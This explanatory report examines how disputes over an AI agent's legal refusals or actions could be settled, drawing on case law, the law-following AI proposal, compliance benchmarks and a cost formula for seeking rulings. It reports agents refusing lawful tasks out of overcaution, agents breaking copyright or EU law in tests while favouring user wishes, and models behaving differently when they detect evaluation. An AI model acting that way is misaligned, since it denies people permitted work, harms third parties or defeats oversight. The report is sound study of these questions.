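# Settling disputes over whether an AI agent's action is lawful: regulators, courts, ombuds offices and legal-review services

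## What a disputed AI refusal is and who could settle it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code. Some agents refuse tasks they assess as illegal. A refusal is disputed when the person who gave the task, or someone else the refusal affects, says that the agent's assessment is mistaken. The opposite dispute arises when an agent goes ahead with a task and someone says it should have refused. People can take a contested legal question to a neutral party, such as a regulator, a court, an ombuds office or a standing panel of legal reviewers. Almost all of these are older than AI agents, so most claims about using them for agents rest on analogy.

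Suppose a customer gives an AI agent the password to her account with an online retailer and asks it to log in and collect the prices on the site. The agent finds that the retailer's terms forbid automated access, replies that logging in may be illegal, and stops. The customer answers that the account is hers, that she may look at the prices whenever she likes, and that it is lawful to have software do this for her.

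The customer is the agent's principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and the deployer is the company that used the model in the product she bought (one company may be both). The retailer is an affected third party because the logins would reach its servers, although it gave the agent no instructions.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that the law today imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. Asking whether "the agent's action" is lawful is therefore shorthand for asking whether the customer, the deployer or the developer would break the law by having the agent do it. The answer may differ for each of them.

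### Three disagreements that look alike

The customer's complaint may be about the law. The main statute in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have shared their passwords, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter then counts as unauthorized access. An agent with only that precedent to go on would have a reasonable basis for stopping.

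In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered an AI agent in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that the judges regarded the agent as a tool and held that its user, rather than Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But they limited the holding to the meaning of "access" in the statute at issue and to the record before them, and in a footnote they left Amazon free to regulate its users through its terms of service.

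This helps the company behind the agent more than it helps the customer. If she is the one accessing the site, she is the one the retailer can pursue. In comments appended to McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. "This is lawful" can mean that an act is not a crime or that it does not breach a contract, so the customer may be right that her act is not a crime even if it breaches a contract.

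A dispute may also raise the legal question of whose law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to comply with law, lists the candidates: the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is based, or where the people its actions affect are located. The survey leaves open who has the authority to choose among these.

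Sometimes both sides accept the same rule but disagree about the facts. They may dispute whether the retailer sent anyone a letter demanding that the access stop, whether the terms the agent found cover the customer's type of account, or whether the agent's requests leave from her own computer or from the deployer's servers. The last point could decide the case. In the Perplexity ruling, as McCarthy recounts it, users reached Amazon through their own computers, and the analysis under the anti-hacking law followed from that. Goldman reads the opinion as inviting close scrutiny of what the provider does to help, with the provider becoming the one who acts past some line not yet defined. A customer who cites the ruling therefore also needs to know how her agent connects.

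The refusal may also have little to do with the law. The developer may have trained the model to decline every login with another person's password, because a simple rule is easier to enforce than a legal analysis or because the company wants a wide margin against lawsuits. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues note in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, that AI companies already train their systems to avoid actions that could expose the companies or their customers to unnecessary legal liability. Such a rule will block some lawful requests along with the unlawful ones.

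Developers also build their own values into AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 refused to produce pictures of a "white couple" while producing couples of other races, although no law required it to. Kolt and colleagues add that the choices behind such policies are often opaque and get little public scrutiny, so a customer who is refused may be unable to tell whether the reason is a statute or a company rule.

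A legal body can answer a disputed question of law. How much it can help with disputed facts depends on the body. A court can hear evidence and make findings, but a regulator giving an advisory opinion relies on the facts as the asker states them, so the opinion is of little use if those facts are wrong. A legal body mostly cannot override a developer's policy that is stricter than the law, because the law sets a minimum (a "lower bound", as Kolt and colleagues describe their own approach) and a company may generally refuse more than the law requires it to refuse.

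If the agent refused because of company policy, the customer could obtain a ruling that collecting the prices is legal, and the agent could still decline. A legal body could also rule on whether the policy itself is unlawful, for example because it discriminates, or whether it breaks a promise the deployer made to her, but those are different questions from the one she started with.

### When the agent acts and someone objects

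The Amazon case is nearly the reverse of the opening example. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon sued in November 2025 over Perplexity's Comet browser and its agent, which can log in to a shopper's account and place orders. Amazon said Perplexity had entered the accounts covertly and ignored repeated requests to stop. A federal judge barred the agent from the site in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in August. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

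All three disagreements can also arise when an agent acts, but the objector is then the third party, a company that says the agent's conduct harmed it. A court can examine that conduct. A refusal leaves a task unfinished, and the customer may lose only an afternoon's work, so few people will go to court over one. Case law on AI agents will therefore probably come from disputes over agents that acted, and anyone who wants to know whether a refusal was mistaken will have to infer it from those cases.

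Such cases are also slow. Nine months passed between Amazon's suit and the appeals ruling, which settled only whether a temporary ban should stand. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain that courts answer legal questions about agents slowly and after the fact, if at all. They have a reason to stress the point because they are promoting their own technical architecture as the remedy, but the Amazon timetable supports their complaint.

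The same paper mentions a suit that California filed against the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026, after alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI agents, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. California alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The dispute seems to be more about what a developer must do to prevent an agent's unlawful act than about whether the act was lawful, and answering one question would not answer the other.

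### The law-following AI proposal

*Law-Following AI*, by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, argues that refusing on legal grounds should be a design requirement for AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings. A law-following AI serves its principal loyally but refuses to follow illegal orders or to use illegal means to a lawful end. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", an agent whose loyalty has no such limit.

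Earlier writers mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code before a machine could obey them. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, since current models can read and reason about legal texts as written. They propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons or necessarily giving them rights. They leave how an agent should work out what the law requires as an open research question.

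Their case rests heavily on government use of AI agents. Immunity rules shield officials and the state from many lawsuits, and fear of prison does not deter an AI agent when a superior gives it an unlawful order. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say they have no strong opinions about regulating agents that work for private principals, because police and civil suits already provide a significant guardrail. Scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the idea. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records that they disagreed over whether liability can discipline private users of agents, but few disputed that it would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

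So the price-collecting agent falls outside the part of the proposal that its authors hold most firmly. It may also fall outside because the proposal does not require agents to obey every law. The core laws it covers include constitutional and criminal law. A law-following agent should refuse to log in against the retailer's wishes if doing so is a computer crime, but the proposal does not clearly call for a refusal if it only breaches the retailer's terms.

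An AI agent that simply does what its principal wants will do wrong for a bad principal. AI researchers have usually proposed adding ethical constraints, which in practice the developer writes. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law as the limit on an agent's obedience because elected legislatures make it, people broadly agree on where to find it, and its rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims. They add that law, unlike ethics, has established processes for authoritatively resolving disputes over what it means and when it applies.

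The claim seems right as a comparison, but some legal rules hardly ever reach a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely to come before a court in a form it could decide. An AI agent working for the government may also have a principal who claims the right to interpret the law. The US president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and the article leaves unresolved whether Congress could require agents that would sometimes refuse to follow one.

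A footnote in the article quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who writes that applying a written law to a particular situation always requires interpretation, and that people often disagree about how to do this. He argues that even if developers made every AI system obey the law, people would still have to do some of the interpreting, because law is legitimate only when its interpreter is democratically appointed or open to democratic criticism. More accurate legal reasoning by machines would not meet that objection, because an agent could be right about a statute and still lack the legitimacy to settle its meaning.

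Both arguments give some reason to care whether a dispute can in practice reach a human decision-maker. If one advantage of law over a developer's ethics is that somebody can settle disagreements about it, much of that advantage is lost when nobody can contest an agent's legal refusals. The customer with the unfinished price list is in much the same position whether an unreviewable refusal cites a statute or company values.

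### External answers and their strength

An external channel is a procedure for determining whether an action is lawful, run by a body independent of the agent, its principal and its developer. A developer's own appeal form does not qualify, even if its staff handle appeals fairly, because the company is reviewing its own product's conduct under rules it wrote. Advice from the customer's lawyer, however good, does not qualify either, because the lawyer works for one side.

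A body's authority is separate from its independence. The Office of Legal Counsel, a unit of the US Department of Justice, uses delegated presidential power to bind the executive branch to a reading of the law. Its opinion would be binding for an AI agent working for a federal agency, but it would not be external, because the office and the agency are both part of the executive branch.

An external answer can be binding, protective or persuasive. The parties must obey a binding answer. If a court with authority over both the customer and the retailer rules that the logins are lawful, the retailer cannot go on treating them as illegal. A protective answer means that the body that gave it will not penalise the person who asked, provided that she described the facts truthfully and keeps to them. The retailer is not bound by that answer and may still sue her. A persuasive answer obliges nobody,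 and its influence depends on the body's reputation and the quality of its reasons. A developer might change the agent's behaviour in response or ignore it.

Four channels could supply such answers. A regulator can issue an advisory opinion, which explains in writing how the law applies to stated facts and usually protects only the person who asked for it. A court can give a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' legal rights and binds them without ordering damages or punishment. An ombuds office independently investigates complaints and recommends, or sometimes imposes, a remedy without a trial. A legal-review service is a standing body of lawyers or adjudicators designated in advance to answer legal questions quickly. The legal force of its answers depends on what the parties or the legislature agreed when they set it up.

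## How an agent judges legality on its own, and how often it is right

An AI agent can decide in seconds, and at almost no cost, whether a login is legal. External channels are slower and mostly more expensive, so their value depends on how often the agent's own judgment is wrong. Lawfare's workshop report notes that an agent would be far less efficient if it had to consult lawyers on every legal question. Agents will therefore settle most legal questions themselves.

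### Reading the law and predicting a court

The research agenda at the end of the law-following AI article describes two ways an agent could judge legality. It could read the statutes and cases and decide for itself what they require, or it could predict what a court would decide and treat the prediction as the answer.

If a customer wants prices from a retailer's site, an agent relying on its own reading of the anti-hacking statute would ask what "without authorization" means, and might conclude that someone with a valid password can authorize software to use it. An agent predicting a court's ruling would ask which court would hear the case and how that court has ruled before. In the Ninth Circuit, *Power Ventures* was a reason to stop once the retailer had objected. The Perplexity ruling of August 2026 changed the likely result, at least for the company behind the agent. A model whose training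 ended in July would miss the change unless it searched for recent cases.

O'Keefe and colleagues warn that an agent might study the legal materials and reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyer shares. A law professor would publish such a conclusion in an article, but an agent would act on it, and they warn that agents too ready to do this could threaten the stability of the legal order. In other cases the agent may find the law indeterminate, so that careful reading gives no answer.

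An agent with orthodox views still needs a method of interpretation, and the choice of method decides some disputes in advance. Kolt and colleagues list it among the choices designers have to make, along with which areas of law the system should follow and how certain its compliance must be. A textualist keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, while a purposivist asks what the law was meant to achieve and might doubt that a law against hacking was aimed at a shopper comparing prices.

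Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent runs into problems whether it follows the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. An agent that follows the spirit has to work out that purpose, which takes moral and social judgment and brings back the disagreements about values that law-following AI was supposed to avoid. The objection seems strongest for vague standards such as "reasonable care". Many rules, such as filing deadlines, need little interpretation.

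O'Keefe and colleagues find predicting rulings more intuitively appealing because it ties the agent to a human source of authority. But it helps little with executive-branch rules that hardly ever reach a judge, since there may be no ruling to predict.

Another problem is what the agent may take into account, since the result of a case depends on more than the law. An agent might correctly predict that it would win because it could bribe the judge, hide the evidence, lie in testimony or persuade the president to grant a pardon. In the retail example, it might disguise its requests so that the retailer never learned of them and never sued. Its prediction would be accurate even though the login could still be a crime.

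O'Keefe and colleagues take a remedy from American federal courts, which must apply state law when they hear certain disputes between citizens of different states. If the state's decisions do not settle the point, the federal judge estimates how the state's highest court would rule. Lawyers call this an "Erie guess", after *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938). The judge may consider the state court's past decisions and reasoning, but not whether the swing justice is easy to bribe. An agent would make its prediction under the same limit, asking how an honest court that knew the facts would apply the law.

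The limit is easy to apply to bribery but harder to apply to influences that are neither corrupt nor part of the legal rule. For example, judges may be more lenient with a sympathetic defendant. If they reliably are, an accurate prediction should account for that leniency, but it is hard to say that sympathy makes the defendant's conduct more lawful.

An agent's prediction is also only a probability, such as a 30 percent chance that a login is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues say that agents should probably sometimes be able to take actions they predict may be unlawful, partly because it is hard to foresee how a law will apply and partly because legal systems need some disobedience to change. They do not propose a threshold, so two agents could agree completely about the law and still disagree about whether to refuse.

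### What developers tell their models

AI developers write documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution and published a new one in January 2026. OpenAI calls its own a model spec. In the usual training process, according to Kolt and colleagues, people or other AI systems grade a model's outputs against these documents, and the developer adjusts the model until its outputs fit them better. Some models can also look up the documents and reason about them before answering.

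According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. Such a general instruction does not specify how doubtful a request's legality must be before the agent should refuse, or what the agent should do when its own reading of the law differs from the ruling it expects from a court.

More detailed guidance could fill these gaps, but the agent would then have to interpret that guidance as well. Kolt and colleagues discuss research on using lawyers' rules for reading statutes to resolve ambiguities in Anthropic's principles. So an agent may be interpreting both a statute and its developer's instructions.

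### Law exams and human judges

Models have become much better at legal reasoning. According to Lawfare's report, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading collection of legal reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades by spring 2025.

An exam question supplies the facts, and the student only has to apply the law. The agent in the retail example has a request and a password, and must find out for itself whether the retailer has objected. A high exam mark is good evidence that a model could answer correctly if given a fair summary of the case, but much weaker evidence of what it will do with an ordinary request.

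Speakers at the workshop also said that a legal test covers the law of only some places, that its questions may leak into the data used to train later models, and that graders often disagree about the quality of a brief or memo. The texts from which models learn law have faults too. Briefs from the largest law firms frequently contain errors, and judges often leave out of their opinions part of the reasoning behind their decisions. This omission matters most for predicting rulings, because a model trained on opinions learns how judges justify their rulings but may learn less about how they reach them.

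In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human judges by giving it an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers created four versions of the case by varying whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but how sympathetic the defendant seemed did not.

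Eric Posner, a law professor, described this and further experiments in a lecture in April 2026. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the defendant's good or bad qualities had a marginal influence on the human judges. In another experiment, judges and models decided which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

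Posner does not read this result as a clear win for the models, though it looks like one. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes the paper's argument that judges' departures from rules are a strength because they let judges avoid results that are bad on moral, social or policy grounds. Posner and Saran also found that GPT-4o decided nearly the same way as law students. They reason that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

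Whether the models' rigidity is an advantage depends on the agent's job. It may be one for an agent deciding whether to log in to a shop, since few people would want that agent to set aside a statute because its customer seemed sympathetic. It would be a disadvantage for an agent meant to predict courts, which would go wrong in the cases where judges depart from the letter of the law. The experiments do not directly measure how well the model predicts courts, because the researchers asked it to decide the case as a judge, not to forecast what the judges would do.

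They also supplied the facts, as an exam does. Posner points out that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. A customer who disputes a refusal would usually start with the agent's stated reasons, and could refute all of them without addressing the actual cause. Some researchers at the Cambridge workshop favored argument graphs, which set out each step from rule to conclusion in symbols that a person can check. Researchers have built these graphs for narrow areas such as American trade secret law, and are still working on combining them with language models.

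One appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue against judges using models to interpret law and conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. A judge who consults a model can disregard its answer, but when an agent interprets a statute in the middle of a task, there may be nobody to overrule it.

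### Whether agents obey the law while they work

Models do much worse when tested on their actions as agents than they do on exams. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with innocent-sounding requests that an agent could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully under EU law. The requests covered data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. The researchers wrote 60 requests by hand, expanded them to 600 and ran each one ten times. They compared the agents' actions with a list of unlawful choices drawn from the legislation.

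The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3 percent of the counted runs, and the worst, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 percent. The paper's text gives the gap as 27.4 points, but its figures are 17.2 points apart. The margins of error are too wide for the ranking to mean much. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Among three Qwen models, the smallest had the best score.

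The researchers also gave Gemini the text of the relevant EU articles and told it to comply, but this made a negligible difference. So ignorance of the law was probably not the main reason for Gemini's failures, and telling an agent to obey a statute may achieve little even when the agent has the text.

Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026), in *Copyright-Bench*, studied a narrower problem in more detail. They asked agents to pick a picture for a commercial website, a piece of merchandise or a pitch to investors. Half of the 200 available pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright, so an agent always had a lawful option. The researchers matched the two kinds to look alike, and an agent could tell them apart only by opening a file that contained the copyright notice.

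They tested 11 models available by December 2025 and gave equivalent tasks to 176 people without legal training. They also varied the wording of the request. These are the shares of website tasks in which the agent or person chose a copyrighted picture:

| | Plain request | Reminder to respect copyright | Hurried request | Hurried, and told not to worry about licenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.7% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
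| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.0% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 25.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45.0% | 18.3% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6% | 24.2% | 53.3% | 64.6% |

An agent that picked a picture at random would choose a copyrighted one about half the time, so on a plain request Llama-4-Scout did no better than chance and the best models did only somewhat better. People did about as badly. The human figures are rough because the 176 people were spread over twelve combinations of task and wording, or about fifteen for each, but the drop after a reminder is too large to be due to chance.

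The copyright reminder helped every model, which shows that the agents could find and understand the notice when they had a reason to look. Supplying legislation in EU-Agent-Bench, by contrast, had a small effect. This may be because the reminder prompted the agents to check a fact, while the EU articles gave them more law to apply. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

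Hui and colleagues then read 100 violations by three models. In about 45 percent, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25 percent, it read the notice and used the picture anyway, because it had lost track of which picture was which or because it assumed the user already had the rights to anything in the project folder. In roughly 10 percent, it recognized the legal risk but put the user's wishes first. The rest varied, and included cases where the agent referred to files that did not exist.

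Most of these failures have little to do with legal reasoning, because an agent that never looks at the notice will make the same mistake however well it understands copyright. Removing the notices made many models choose copyrighted pictures substantially more often. Giving agents a web search tool also raised the rate in several settings, perhaps because it distracted them from the files they already had.

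Both studies tested models that are no longer the newest, and later ones may check more carefully. EU-Agent-Bench examined only an agent's first response to each request. The researchers in both studies needed an answer key, so they chose situations where they considered the law clear. This left out cases where informed people disagree about the answer, and disputed refusals are often of that kind.

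Hernandez Delgado also raises the possibility that an agent might obey the law under evaluation and break it later. Experiments have shown that capable models can recognize when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior. If that happened here, the real rates would be worse than the measured ones. The copyright violations mostly looked like carelessness, though, which an agent trying to impress its examiners would presumably have avoided.

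### Wrongful refusals

Neither study measures how often agents refuse lawful tasks, which is the error the customer with the unfinished price list complains about. In Copyright-Bench, every task could be done lawfully, and the agents finished more than 98 percent of them. That result doesn't show what they would do with a lawful request that sounds illegal.

Lichkovski and colleagues discarded every EU-Agent-Bench run in which the agent did not use the tool that the task required, so the results exclude any run in which the agent declined on legal grounds. In the worst category, only about 30 percent of runs remained. The researchers think that rewording the requests probably caused most of this loss.

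A proper measurement would need requests that are lawful but look suspicious, such as a customer's request to log in to her own account, along with answers from lawyers who knew all the facts. It would also have to record who was refused, because an average refusal rate could look acceptable even if one group received most of the mistaken refusals. Lawfare's report describes how an agent might learn in training that men commit more violent crime than women, and then refuse a man something it would do for a woman.

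Without such figures, it is unclear whether AI agents more often take unlawful actions or refuse lawful ones. The two studies show that agents often acted unlawfully in late 2025. Wrongful refusals could also be common, because the same agent can be careless about copyright notices and overcautious about passwords.

### One-sided facts and repeated mistakes

An agent usually hears only from its principal, who has chosen what to mention, whereas a court hears from both parties before it rules. The customer may not tell the agent that the retailer sent her a warning letter last month, or may not know about the letter herself. The retailer would bring it up at once but is not in the conversation.

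A one-sided account can also lead to a wrongful refusal. The agent might find terms that forbid automated access and stop, unaware that the retailer had given this customer written permission. Better legal reasoning would not help in either case, because the agent would be working from the wrong facts. It can search for more information, but only in places its tools can access, and private letters are rarely available online.

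Copyright-Bench shows that a principal's framing can affect how often a model breaks the rules, even when it doesn't change the legal status of any picture. When the user dismissed concerns about licensing, the open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, broke the rules more often than after a plain request. The proprietary models broke them less often, and Hui and colleagues suggest that the mere mention of licenses may have made those models more careful.

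The agents that assumed the user had already bought the rights to the picture were wrong in the test, though in an ordinary office they would often have been right. Only the user or the seller knows whether the user has a license, so the agent has to ask one of them or guess.

The other weakness is that copies of a model can all make the same mistake. If one judge misreads a statute, other judges can read it differently, and their disagreement is a sign that something is wrong. But a developer may run the same model for millions of customers. Suppose the model answers 95 percent of legal questions correctly. If its errors were random, a customer who asked again would probably get the right answer. If it always misreads the same 5 percent of rules, every customer whose task involves one of those rules gets the wrong answer, and asking another copy produces the same error.

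Real models fall between these extremes. In Copyright-Bench, the same model sometimes chose lawfully and sometimes did not, so its copies shared a tendency but not every mistake. In Posner's experiment on which jurisdiction's law to apply, the models were completely consistent. Such consistency is useful when the shared answer is right, but it also makes agreement among copies poor evidence that the answer is right.

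O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a similar effect from the courts. If a single district judge could change how all law-following agents interpret a law, that judge's mistakes and peculiar legal philosophy would spread much further than they do today. A model's own misreading can spread just as far, with no published opinion for anyone to appeal.

Even when an agent reads a rule correctly, it can cause trouble if every copy applies the rule in the same way. Participants in the Cambridge workshop pointed out that automated compliance could give force to rules that authorities rarely enforce and that legislators never meant anyone to apply so strictly. For example, a customer who knows that a retailer tolerates some automated browsing may ignore the term that prohibits it. If every copy of an agent treats that term as binding, customers who use the agent no longer benefit from the retailer's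 tolerance.

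## Deciding whether to send a dispute out, and preparing the question

An external channel is worth using when the mistakes it prevents would cost more than the fee and the wait. Most disputed refusals probably fail that test on their own, because the tasks are small and legal procedures are expensive. A short formula helps to find the exceptions. It uses six quantities:

- q is the chance that the act is lawful.
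- B is the value lost if the agent refuses a lawful act.
- H is the harm done if the agent carries out an unlawful act.
- r is the external body's error rate.
- F is its fee.
- D is the expected loss from delay.

An agent working alone can refuse or act. Refusing is a mistake only if the act was lawful, so it costs qB on average. Acting is a mistake only if the act was unlawful, so it costs (1 − q)H. The agent's best choice is whichever costs less. If it asks an external body and follows the answer, it goes wrong only when the body does, and the expected cost is:

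r[qB + (1 − q)H] + F + D

Asking makes sense when this total is smaller than both qB and (1 − q)H.

### The retailer example with numbers

Suppose the customer runs a business and needs the retailer's prices to set her own, so the list is worth $10,000 to her. An unlawful login would do $50,000 of harm, counting the retailer's losses and the legal consequences. The agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the login is lawful, and the external body is wrong 5 percent of the time. These figures are illustrative.

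Refusing costs $7,000 on average and acting costs $15,000, so the agent should refuse even though it thinks the login is probably lawful. The customer may accept the 70 percent estimate and still object because she thinks the harm would be less than $50,000. In that case, a ruling on the law would not address their disagreement.

Following an external answer costs $1,100 before the fee and the delay, which is $5,900 less than refusing. The fee and the cost of the delay together should therefore be no more than $5,900 for this one task. A $100,000 lawsuit would be far too expensive for a single price list, but it could pay for itself if the ruling also settled later tasks that raise the same question. It would take 17 tasks, at $5,900 each, to cover the cost of the lawsuit.

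Tasks that expire before the ruling do not count toward the case for suing. If the customer needs the prices this week and the court rules next year, she goes without them, just as if the agent had refused. A deployer that has hundreds of such requests now but expects few next year therefore has a weak case.

The result depends heavily on how sure the agent is:

| Chance the login is lawful | Cost of refusing | Cost of acting | Cost of following an external answer | Saving before fee and delay | Tasks needed to repay $100,000 |
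|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $45,000 | $2,300 | none | never |
| 30% | $3,000 | $35,000 | $1,900 | $1,100 | 91 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $25,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 | 29 |
| 70% | $7,000 | $15,000 | $1,100 | $5,900 | 17 |
| 83% | $8,300 | $8,500 | $840 | $7,460 | 14 |
| 90% | $9,000 | $5,000 | $700 | $4,300 | 24 |
| 99% | $9,900 | $500 | $520 | none | never |

An answer is most valuable when the action has about an 83 percent chance of being lawful, because refusing and acting are then equally bad and the agent has no good option on its own. At 50 percent, an answer is less than half as valuable because refusing is clearly better.

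Asking does not help when the agent is already very sure either way. Suppose an agent is 90 percent sure the login is illegal, and a fairly reliable body then says it is legal. The agent should raise its estimate that the login is legal from 10 percent to about 68 percent, which is still too low to justify acting. If the answer is only persuasive, the agent would refuse whatever the body said, so it has no reason to pay for the answer.

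The saving also depends on the external body's accuracy. In the 70 percent case, each extra percentage point of error reduces the saving by $220. At a 20 percent error rate, the lawsuit pays for itself after 39 tasks, and at about 32 percent the saving disappears. Legal bodies' error rates are hard to measure because the usual way to check a ruling is to get another ruling.

A single error rate also doesn't show whether the body tends to forbid lawful acts or permit unlawful ones. In the example, a cautious regulator that forbids one lawful act in ten and permits no unlawful ones would cost $700 per task. A lax regulator that permits one unlawful act in ten and forbids no lawful ones would cost $1,500.

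The body may also decline to answer, as American courts do with hypothetical cases. If the chance of an answer is 50% and the fee is due either way, the lawsuit needs 34 tasks instead of 17 to justify the fee.

### What economists say about advice before acting

Economists have asked a similar question about people and their lawyers. An early paper, *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts* (Shavell, 1988), examines the decision to obtain advice and whether that advice benefits society.

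Advice is valuable only if it might change a decision. Kaplow and Shavell (1990), in *Legal Advice About Acts Already Committed*, give an example of a person deciding which facts to reveal to a tribunal. She thinks there is a 90 percent chance that one rule applies and a 10 percent chance that another does. Without advice, she reveals the fact that suits the more likely rule and faces an expected penalty of 2.6. A lawyer who knew the rule would reduce the expected penalty to 2.1. The entire 0.5 reduction comes from the one case in ten where the lawyer would tell her to reveal something else.

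Legal advice is more useful to a person before she acts than afterwards, because it can still change what she does. Yet people often act without it. Kaplow and Shavell explain that many acts bring a penalty only if they cause harm, and even then nobody may notice or sue, so someone who waits will often never need a lawyer.

That reasoning applies to the customer with one price list, but it applies less well to a deployer whose agent meets the same question thousands of times. Such a deployer is much more likely to be sued eventually, and can spread the cost of early advice over all those tasks.

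Legal advice may also be worth more or less to the person paying for it than to society. Kaplow and Shavell (1992), in *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, find that under strict liability, where people pay for any harm they cause, they seek the socially optimal amount of advice about what they will owe. Under a negligence rule, where only careless people pay, they seek too much, because someone who learns how to just meet the standard of care owes nothing, even for harm she still causes.

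The same divergence can affect the choice of H. If the customer counts only the $5,000 she expects to pay when a login is unlawful, and ignores the retailer's losses, acting costs her $1,500 on average and refusing costs $7,000. She would tell the agent to go ahead, and an external answer would save her only $1,075. She and the retailer could therefore disagree about whether to seek an external answer even if they agreed on the odds and the formula.

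### Learning to defer

Computer scientists study a version of this problem called learning to defer, in which a system learns when to use its own prediction and when to consult an expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to papers from 2018 and 2020. The standard rule is to ask the expert when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) includes delay, which corresponds to D, among an expert's possible costs.

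Systems built this way consult experts less often as the fee rises. In a forecasting test in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026), the system consulted an expert every time when advice was free, 39.9 percent of the time at a fee of 1.6, and never at a fee of 6.4. At the highest fee, always consulting cost more than twice as much as never consulting.

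*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the idea to a junior AI agent that can pass a task to a more reliable senior one. Ignoring the cost of the junior's remaining work, the junior should escalate when its confidence falls below the senior's reliability minus the ratio of the fee to the loss from an error. If the senior is right 95 percent of the time and the fee is 2 percent of the loss, the threshold is 93 percent. This version assigns the same loss to every error, so it suits calculations better than legal disputes, where wrongly refusing and wrongly acting can cause very different losses.

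All these rules need a good estimate of the agent's reliability, and language models are poor at estimating their own. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan. Each model then chose between acting on its prediction and passing the case to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons.

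The models also differed widely in how readily they referred cases to someone else. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would refer half its cases. For GPT-5-mini this was about 53 percent. For two other models it was above 100 percent, so they would refer most cases even if they were certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones.

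Instructions helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as asking, and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly whether to ask 87.1 percent of the time, up from 64.7 percent. After further training, a small Qwen model chose correctly almost every time if the prompt stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be, and about 84 percent of the time if it didn't.

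Nobody can give an agent such a figure for a disputed point of law, and the tests of agents' legal compliance do not provide one. The deployer should therefore try a range of values for q. In the retailer example, an immediate answer costing $500 is worth buying if q is anywhere from 25 percent to nearly 98 percent, so a rough guess is enough. For the $100,000 lawsuit, the decision could depend on the estimate.

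### What the rule leaves out

The formula measures every loss in dollars. A price list has a dollar value, but the release of someone's medical records or a wrongful arrest has no obvious one. Entering a very large number for H doesn't solve this, because the choice of number in effect decides the result. In the retailer example, if H exceeds about $443,000, the formula favors refusing without asking, because even a 5 percent risk of wrongly receiving permission has a higher expected cost than losing the task.

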